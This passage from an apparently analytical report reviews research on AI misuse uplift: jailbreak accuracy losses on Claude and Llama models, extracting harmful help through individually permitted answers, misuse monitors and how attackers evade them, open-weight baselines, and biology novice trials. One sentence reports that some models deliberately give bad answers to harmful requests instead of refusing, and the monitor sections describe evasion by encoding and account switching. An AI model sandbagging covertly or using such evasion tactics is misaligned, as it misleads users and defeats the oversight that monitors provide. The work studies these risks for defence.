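B is the normal model's accuracy, and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If a model normally gets 80% right and a jailbroken version gets 60%, the tax is 25%. Because J excludes refusals, a jailbreak that rarely gets the model to answer can still have a low tax.

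Marking benchmark answers takes no judgment, and researchers can compare the jailbroken model's results with the normal model's. An expert has to mark answers to real questions about weapons, and outside researchers usually have no unguarded version of the model for comparison.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, varied across five benchmarks and reached 92%. The jailbreak with the highest tax was PAIR, in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school math problems, but in one of the tests PAIR reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced the same model's accuracy, so the instructions to refuse had not damaged its ability. Jailbreaks with a high success rate did not necessarily have a low tax. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training, PAIR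 and a related method got answers to more than 99% of the reworded math problems, but the model lost up to 26% of its accuracy under some jailbreaks.

Souly and colleagues had rated PAIR as one of the few effective jailbreaks. The two results are compatible if PAIR produces answers that are specific and convincing but often wrong. Rewriting may also damage a maths problem more than a request for general instructions, because losing one number can make the answer wrong. However, in one version of the attack, Nikolić's team told the rewriting model not to change the original question. Ratings of how convincing an answer is can't show which explanation is right.

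Some details of the scoring affect the size of the tax. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter right, so guessing would lower Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the biology questions from 79% to about 25%, which limits the tax from guessing to about 68%. On the maths problems, accuracy can fall to zero. Some jailbreaks got answers to fewer than one biology question in five. Their tax compares accuracy on the answered questions with normal accuracy on the whole set, and the answered questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

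Souly and colleagues had already found signs that jailbreaks make models less accurate in two other experiments. They tested their 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions. Refusals were not a factor in either experiment, so lower scores meant worse answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in safeguarded models tended to lower the scores the most.

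If this were true of jailbreaks in general, it would be good news for developers, because the methods that got past refusals would also make the answers less accurate. Nikolić and colleagues also found no sign that more capable models lose less accuracy. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar losses under most jailbreaks, and the losses were not consistently larger on harder maths problems than on easy ones.

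### Stronger Claude models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported a different result for newer models, based on tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic and had access to both published jailbreaks and ones that outside experts had developed against the company's real safeguards. They used five sets of harmless questions about biology and related science. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

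The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points, when set to its maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. The percentages are relative losses, calculated like the tax above.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal and jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal and jailbroken | Relative loss |
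|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to bioweapons) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

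Most of the loss that remains in Opus comes from CloningScenarios. Without that test, the average relative loss would be about 3.5%. CloningScenarios appears to have only about 33 questions, since its normal scores are all multiples of 1/33, so each question is worth about three percentage points. The loss is high partly because the model became so good at these questions when it wasn't jailbroken. With maximum effort, its normal score rose from 75.8% to 97.0%, while its jailbroken score rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the relative loss increased even though jailbroken users got better answers.

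The accuracy a jailbroken model keeps matters more to Ben than the share it loses. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range Claude model, did without a jailbreak. If a developer released a stronger model and relied on a fixed 20% loss of accuracy from jailbreaking to offset the danger, the model's improvement could easily exceed that loss.

The simplest explanation for the trend is that weak models can't read the question. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request with a code. Zhu's team examined transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and success at decoding. Opus 4.5 could decode several schemes that Haiku could not. Jailbreaks without codes lowered Haiku's accuracy considerably but mostly had little effect on the stronger models.

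This may also explain the disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues about capability. A stronger model can decode text that a weaker one can't, but no model can recover a number that a rewriting program has deleted from a sum. The two teams also tested different model families, and the Llama models lacked the long reasoning that helped Opus. Their scoring differed too. Zhu's team measured accuracy over all questions, so a refusal triggered by a suspicious-looking prompt counted as lost ability. Nobody has run the same jailbreaks on both families to separate these explanations.

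Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each test demands by comparing models' accuracy when they answered immediately with their best accuracy after reasoning. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because they used only five tests, which also differ in subject and length. Length does seem to matter, since jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt generally reduced accuracy more.

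An average over 28 jailbreaks also includes many that no longer work. On 25 harmful biology requests, most of the jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some complicated codes got past between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, so an attacker using them does face a trade-off between evasion and quality. However, an automated attack that evaded the classifiers more than 90% of the time reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%.

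### From single questions to whole projects

These figures all come from separate questions, but Ben needs a series of answers that work together, so a small loss of accuracy could matter more to him. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the accuracy of each answer from 99% to 97%, a relative loss of 2%. If errors are independent and Ben corrects none of them, his chance of getting 20 correct answers in a row falls from 82% to 54%. Asking each question again and comparing the answers would recover some of that loss.

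Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on longer work, in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 used software tools and assistant agents to carry out biology research tasks. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40% in relative terms, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. The losses ranged from about 2% for one simple code to 76% for another method.

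This is the best evidence for a lasting jailbreak tax, but it isn't strong. The agent had to encode all its work to avoid detection by a monitor, but it lapsed into plain text in between a quarter and three-quarters of its turns, depending on the code. A real monitor could have caught those lapses, and avoiding them might have reduced the agent's ability further. On the other hand, the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker might find an adaptation that reduces ability less. AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark for agents, found little loss of ability, though Nikolić and colleagues point out that it tested only one jailbreak method.

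The multiple-choice format probably makes the tax on single questions look smaller than it is. In five of the ten ways of asking, the model worked on the disguised question first and then received the answer options in plain text, so it could pick a sensible-looking option even if it had misread the question. Ben gets no list of options, and if he typed one out, a classifier might block it. Guessing also hides some of the loss. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so if we count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing gives, Haiku's loss on that test rises from 39% to 64%. Opus's loss rises only from 6% to 8%, so the stronger model still has the advantage.

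A harder problem is that the questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the same losses would occur on dangerous ones. But the false replies that Wu's team collected show that some models deliberately answer harmful requests badly instead of refusing. A model has no reason to spoil an answer about ordinary biology, so tests like Zhu's would miss this behaviour. To measure it, researchers would need experts to mark answers to dangerous questions, and an unguarded version of the same model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to such versions.

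The results also cover only one company's models and one scientific field. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold elsewhere and call for tests on other model families and on chemical, nuclear and radiological topics. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Even so, Zhu and colleagues give sound practical advice about safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify releasing a model. They say that a safety case should not count on jailbreaks making a model much worse, and that a developer should assume no such protection unless it has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. Because attackers can choose their method, a developer should use the smallest tax among the jailbreaks that get past the safeguards and are within an attacker's means to find, rather than the average. That tax was about 2% for single biology questions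 on the strongest model tested, so Target B depends almost entirely on how hard it is to find a jailbreak and keep using it.

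## Benchmark tests of uplift assembled from permitted answers

Ben can get help from a model without breaking its rules by asking only for things they allow and working out the rest himself. A filter that checks each answer separately then has nothing to block.

A payroll clerk may refuse to say what Carol earns but tell anyone a department's total salary bill. Someone who gets the total just before Carol joins and again just after can work out her salary by subtraction, even though the rules permitted both answers. Investigators of real AI misuse have described requests that looked just as harmless individually, and since 2024 researchers have tried to measure how much such requests can add to a person's capabilities.

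### Measuring the gain over a weaker model

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is a set of harmful tasks. The first term is the share of them that an attacker completes correctly with the help of a strong, guarded model. The second is the share that a weaker, unguarded model completes when asked directly. If the attacker completes 50 tasks in 100 and the weak model completes 30, Δ is 20 percentage points. Because Δ is a difference, it stays small when both rates are tiny, whereas the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use can still be large. A small model plays the attacker, so no person takes part in the measurement. Brown and colleagues describe such models as cheap but imperfect substitutes for non-experts.

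The test questions have to meet three conditions. They must be too hard for weak models, or the attacker doesn't need a strong one. Guarded models must refuse them, or the attacker can just ask. And strong helpful-only models must be able to answer them, or there is nothing to extract. Existing question sets each failed at least one of these conditions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set on weapons-related knowledge, so WMDP could not test safeguards.

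Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, then filtered the 4,800 candidates. They first dropped questions on which three strong models disagreed, which left 4,042. They then dropped those that Claude was willing to answer, which left 1,227. Finally, they dropped those that weak models could answer, which left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the 4,800.

A question passed that last filter if the weak models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. Models guessing at random among four options would have let about 63% of the questions through, but only about 4% passed. Small models that anyone can download could evidently answer most of the questions Claude refused, or at least rule out the wrong options, so Claude's refusals withheld very little on those questions.

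The filter also determines the baseline. The researchers chose the 50 questions because weak models do badly on them, so Δ applies to questions that are hard for weak models, not to dangerous questions in general. If a guarded model added 25 points on those 50 and nothing on the other refused questions, its average uplift over all 1,227 would be about one point. That average could mislead, though, because if Ben needs 40 answers and a free model supplies 38, he is still stuck without the other two.

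### What attackers got from GPT-5

When asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the 50 questions because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. An attacker who used only the answers GPT-5 gave reached 50.6%, even though GPT-5 refused about half of the attacker's requests.

The definition of uplift compares the attacker's score with the weak model's, so subtracting 1.3 from 50.6 to get 49 points would overstate it. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, does about as well on these questions as guessing, which would score 25%. When it worked through them in the same way as the attacker but without GPT-5, it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5 therefore added between 17 and 26 points.

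Permitted answers had the clearest advantage over jailbreaks against the strictest model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and jailbreaks did slightly better against it than permitted answers did (89% against 82%). The two methods did about equally well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers who get better at blocking jailbreaks should therefore expect more attackers to try permitted answers.

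On harmless questions that a model would have answered anyway, collecting partial answers produced worse results than asking directly. Three strong models had agreed on every answer to the 50 biology questions, so an unguarded model of that class should get nearly all of them right, but permitted answers from GPT-5 led to correct answers on about half. With the least damaging jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues ran past Anthropic's classifiers, the model lost only 2% of its accuracy, so an attacker who had a jailbreak that good would do better to use it than to collect permitted answers.

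With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so a different 50 of the same kind might have given anything from the high thirties to the low sixties. Even the low end of that range is far above 18.7%. The answer key is a more serious weakness. An answer counted as correct if the three strong models agreed on it, and nobody checked it in a laboratory, so an error that all three share would be marked correct. A companion set of 15 cybersecurity questions showed smaller gains, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with.

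Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoided the problem of the answer key by using hacking exercises, where success is obvious. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard exercises with a standard set-up, but solved 37% to 40% when it could hand parts of the work to GPT-5.2, which never saw the whole task. Developers usually permit such exercises, so the exercises are a stand-in for real attacks, but they show a gain in work completed and not just in questions answered.

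### Limiting what answers reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, offer a theory of why filters miss this. They call someone who wants a model to print a forbidden text a security adversary, and someone who wants to know the answer to a forbidden question an inferential adversary. Ann is a security adversary, and she either gets her text or doesn't. Ben is an inferential adversary, and he can make progress by degrees, so Glukhov and colleagues measure how far a set of answers moves his beliefs:

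leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Each p is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer, before or after talking to the model. If this probability rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still gives the correct answer less than a 1% chance.

In their experiments, a small model attacked a larger one protected by filters. On biology questions, average leakage was 0.95 with permitted requests and 0.43 with the PAIR jailbreak, and the permitted requests set off the filters less than a third as often. On chemistry questions, the difference for the same attacker was too small to rule out chance. Brown and colleagues object that the questions came from WMDP, which strong models mostly answer outright, so the experiment could show leakage past a filter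 but not much uplift.

The theory also describes a defence in which the developer guarantees that no single answer will leak more than ε on average, whatever the attacker asks or believed beforehand. Leakage adds up, so k answers can leak as much as kε, or more if the answers depend on one another in certain ways. To keep the total within a budget B, the developer has to limit each answer's leakage to B/k.

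One way to keep the leakage from each answer within a limit ε is to return the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. If the most revealing answer possible would leak L, t has to be ε/L. In an invented example where L is 1, the total leakage budget is 0.5 and an attacker can make 50 requests, each answer may leak 0.01, so the model gives a real answer one time in a hundred. An honest user with a question in the same area gets the same treatment, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's usefulness to that user falls by the same factor, which in this example means to 1%.

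Random blanks are a crude tool, but any method with the same guarantee has a proven cap on how much an honest user can learn. The cap depends partly on how close the user's question is to a forbidden one. A vaccine researcher, whose questions overlap with a weapon-maker's, could lose a great deal of information, while a historian of the Hanseatic League could lose almost none.

The undecidability theorems show only that a general filter must make mistakes, while this result quantifies what must be given up to prevent them. Nobody can calculate that loss for a real model, because it would require finding the most revealing answer to every possible request for every possible starting belief. The guarantee is also stricter than most developers would want. It covers an attacker who already has every piece of information but one, and it counts knowing an answer as the harm, even though the attacker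 would still have to act on it.

Much of the loss of usefulness comes from assuming that the model can't see a user's earlier conversations. An attacker can then open a new conversation for each request, so the model has to treat every question as though it might be one of fifty that together serve a harmful purpose. A service that remembers what each customer has asked could answer normally until a worrying pattern appears.

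### Watching accounts over time

Brown and colleagues tested this kind of memory. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a free classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the attackers' permitted requests. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

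Next they had a classifier evaluate an account's most suspicious requests as a group. This raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the score of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86.

Despite such scores, the monitors raised mostly false alarms once a threshold was set. When Brown and colleagues tuned the account monitor to catch 90% of the misuse, only 13% to 19% of its alarms were correct, or four to seven false alarms for each true one. For the monitor that judged each request separately, the share of correct alarms started at 16% and fell almost to zero as attackers mixed in more harmless requests. The account monitor's memory of earlier requests made it much less vulnerable to this tactic.

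Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, had more success by tracking what users had obtained rather than how suspicious they sounded. Experts list the components that each type of attack requires, and the monitor records which ones a user has obtained across all their sessions. In 336 test cases, this cumulative monitor caught 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. About 95% of the cumulative monitor's alarms were correct.

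That last figure depends on a test set with roughly as many attacks as harmless cases, and it implies that the monitor flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, a monitor with the same error rates would flag nearly 500 innocent people for every attacker it caught. This is why *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) judges monitors by how much they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms, since a company can realistically stop or escalate only a small fraction of its harmless traffic. An alarm can lead to a closer look instead of a ban, which makes errors less serious, but a person or another system still has to review it. The checklist also covers only the attacks that experts thought of in advance.

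Both systems rely on each person having one account, so someone who opens a new account starts with a clean record. Isak and Dressman call opening new accounts the obvious countermeasure to their own method. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts take money and effort, especially if the company checks payment details or identity, and that frequent switching may itself look odd. Account monitoring raises c, the cost per request in Target B, by an amount that nobody in these studies measured and that depends on how hard it is to get another account.

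Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor for attackers who use many accounts. It groups similar requests from all users, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews its contents together. They hid attacks in simulated traffic to compare it with an ordinary monitor:

| Harmless traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor across accounts | Ordinary monitor |
|---|---|---|
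| 10 times as much | caught 81–87% of attacks, refusing 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations | caught 75%, refusing 2.7% |
| 100 times as much | caught 66%, refusing 1.5% | caught 55%, refusing 1.5% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, so some attackers may have got much of what they wanted before being blocked, although this monitor tended to step in earlier than the ordinary one. A bigger limitation is the ratio of harmless conversations to attacks, which is probably far higher than 100 to 1 on a real service. In tests, the monitor's advantage over the ordinary one narrowed as the proportion of harmless traffic grew. Refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations would also be hard to accept at scale, since it means 15,000 refusals in every million.

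Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The team used the weaknesses they found to improve it. The red-teamers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks it was not designed for, because people reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. Even so, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that their method does not solve the problem, since an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still finish part of a task.

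### Open-weight models as a rising baseline

No monitor sees what people do with a model on their own computers. The second term in Δ therefore depends on the best open-weight model an attacker can run, and Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with stronger ones in the attacker's hands:

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With permitted answers from GPT-5 | With permitted answers from Gemini 2.5 |
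|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 25% (chance) | 51% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-5's uplift falls from about 25 points to 10 and then to zero, though the zero has a margin of error of about six points and the researchers had fine-tuned their method only for the smallest model. Over the same three rows, the attacker's success rate goes from 51% to 78% and then 73%. So a low Δ can mean that the attacker is already well equipped, in which case guarding GPT-5 more tightly would achieve little.

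Gemini still added 12 points to the strongest of the three, because models have different strengths. Brown and colleagues point out that even a company selling access to the same model an attacker has at home could provide uplift, through faster hardware or better tools. Guarded models can also raise the baseline. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that permitted outputs helped open-weight models close about 40% of the capability gap between them and an unrestricted frontier model.

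An open-weight model belongs in the baseline only if people can get it to help, and doing so costs little. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a person with basic expertise could strip the safety training from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars. Some models hardly need this modification. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the later Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

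A developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data withstood more retraining by attackers than earlier studies had tried. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that the missing knowledge explains this resistance. Two models can give the same answers and still respond differently to retraining because their parameters encode those answers differently. The researchers changed only the encoding in an unfiltered model and, with little computation, gave it the same apparent resistance. They conclude that filtering may contribute little or nothing to the resistance of filtered models. If the researchers are right, filtered models are less of an exception to the rising baseline than they seemed.

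How fast the baseline rises depends on how far open-weight models trail the best guarded ones, and estimates of that lag vary with the subject and the test. In *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, the research group Epoch AI put the overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a cyber lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These estimates may be too low. An analysis called *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

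Measuring a lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the leading models have just improved sharply, as they did in cybersecurity in April 2026. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. On 41 tests of turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, which is the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on 20 tests on average. Safeguards on the leading models therefore kept considerable capability from attackers that month.

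In biology, closed models may have had less of an advantage over open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, when released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting. Other open-weight models did about as well. A closed model compared with these open-weight models would have shown almost no uplift on that test.

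The baseline doesn't come back down. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual misusers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the release of weights as irreversible because copies persist. Guarding a particular model therefore delays misuse. If the lag is six months, a patient misuser can get roughly the same help six months later for the cost of running an open-weight model, so W, the most that person would spend on getting past safeguards today, is only the value of a six-month head start. That could be a lot to a criminal with a newly discovered software flaw, which defenders may soon patch, but someone planning a weapon over several years might wait.

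Defenders can use the same six months to fix flaws before attackers can find them with unguarded tools, and as long as the leading models keep improving, each new generation brings another such period. It is harder to say how much harm the delay prevents. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns against inferring this from the release dates, because misusers also take time to switch models, and having a capable model is not the same as carrying out an attack.

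## Trials with people: does access to the text produce the ability?

Withholding a model's help from misusers prevents harm only if they could have made use of that help. Researchers can test this by giving one group unrestricted access to a model and another group only the internet, then comparing what the two groups can do. The group with the model doesn't need a jailbreak to get answers, so the comparison shows how much the answers help.

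Anthropic, which has run several of these trials, argues that a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, and that the model should be compared with the internet, the easiest alternative to reach. Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. In the Anthropic trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The trial still tested only what people could write, and someone who can write such a plan may be unable to carry it out.

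### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in which people did the physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read forums. One group of 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Network filters blocked AI tools for the other 76.

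Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

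| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and people with strong forecasting records | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The P value is 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. U, the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, is 0.79, so by that measure the models seem to have made people perform slightly worse.

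Nine successes are too few to support that reading. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

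The trial is better evidence against the large effect that people expected than against a smaller one. Based on a standard 95% interval calculated from the counts, models could plausibly have added at most about seven percentage points, less than half the 15 points forecast. The result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a doubling of a small chance remains possible and could matter for a harm as large as an epidemic.

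Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the trial together, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a modest reduction, no effect and more than a doubling, but the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

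Results for partial progress were more consistent. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. For each of the four tasks, the researchers estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further. The clearest single gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the group with models completed the task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

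Partial progress has some value for a person with more time. Ben has five months, and someone who has passed the early steps after eight weeks may be more likely to succeed eventually than someone still stuck on the first.

Some conditions of the trial made the work easier than it would be for Ben. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Other conditions made the work harder. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only four hours of training in how to use a model. The net effect of these differences can't be calculated, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often a real attempt would work.

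The comparison is also with a world without AI, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, so it measures what AI as a whole has added rather than what any one model with safeguards adds.

A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave employees with no laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet and an AI reasoning model. It had about ten participants, so it could detect only a very large effect, and its results were inconclusive.

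### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

People drew opposite lessons from the Active Site result. Some took it as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as one would expect if laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The disagreement matters for Target B because, if skill is the barrier, better text will not help novices much and withholding text will not protect the public much. If the barrier was bad advice, it will disappear as models improve.

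Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their team came from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute. They focused on molecular cloning, which begins with choices made at a computer and ends with work by hand.

In the original analysis, hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials, 56 of those appeared to have requested the right ones, and only 12 went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several options that included the right ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in the final attempt, they found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the wrong method, leaving only 29 whose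 choices could have worked.

The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than the 12 out of 56, or 21%, implied by the original figures. Both stages stopped many people, since only about half of the 60 made workable choices and fewer than half of those then succeeded at the hands-on step. If better advice had led all 60 to make workable choices and 41% had then succeeded by hand, about 25 people would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did.

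Twenty-five is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. The counts also describe only the group with models. They help explain why people in that group failed, but they don't measure how much better it did than the internet group.

The reanalysis shows that the trial can't settle whether hands-on skill is the barrier, because so many participants carried out a plan that was already wrong. It also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but better answers to last year's questions are only part of what a novice needs, since 17 people failed even though their choices were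 right.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, who also write for SecureBio, dispute the idea of a skill barrier more directly. They argue that “tacit knowledge” covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn basic manual techniques; weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in the right order or recognise common failures; and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document describes. They believe that the simplest routes to misuse require only the foundational skills, so a novice may never need the expert judgment that takes years to acquire.

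They argue that the basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. Most of those people had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, all of which Ben lacks.

The Active Site trial is a closer test, and it supports both sides to some extent. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture in eight weeks without AI or instruction, far more than the researchers had expected for a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. Only five of the group's 76 members completed all three core tasks. Eight weeks is near the low end of the "weeks to months" that Jia and colleagues allow for running a procedure, so most novices could fail in a trial of that length even if those estimates are right.

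Novices' manual skill would also matter less if machines did more of the work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. The laboratory was simulated, so the test left out much of what goes wrong in a real one, but it covers automation, which a trial with novices at a bench would miss.

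### Larger gains at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much more uplift on tasks that people could complete at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of 2025 with their normal safeguards in place.

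Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, about three and a half times the roughly 5% of novices without them. This is a large gain, though novices with models still got most answers wrong. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time, so the scores don't show that a novice with a model is better than an expert who also has ample time.

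The results for six of the eight question sets also depend on only ten of the 57 participants. These ten had no scientific background and switched between working with models and without them. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one longer task each.

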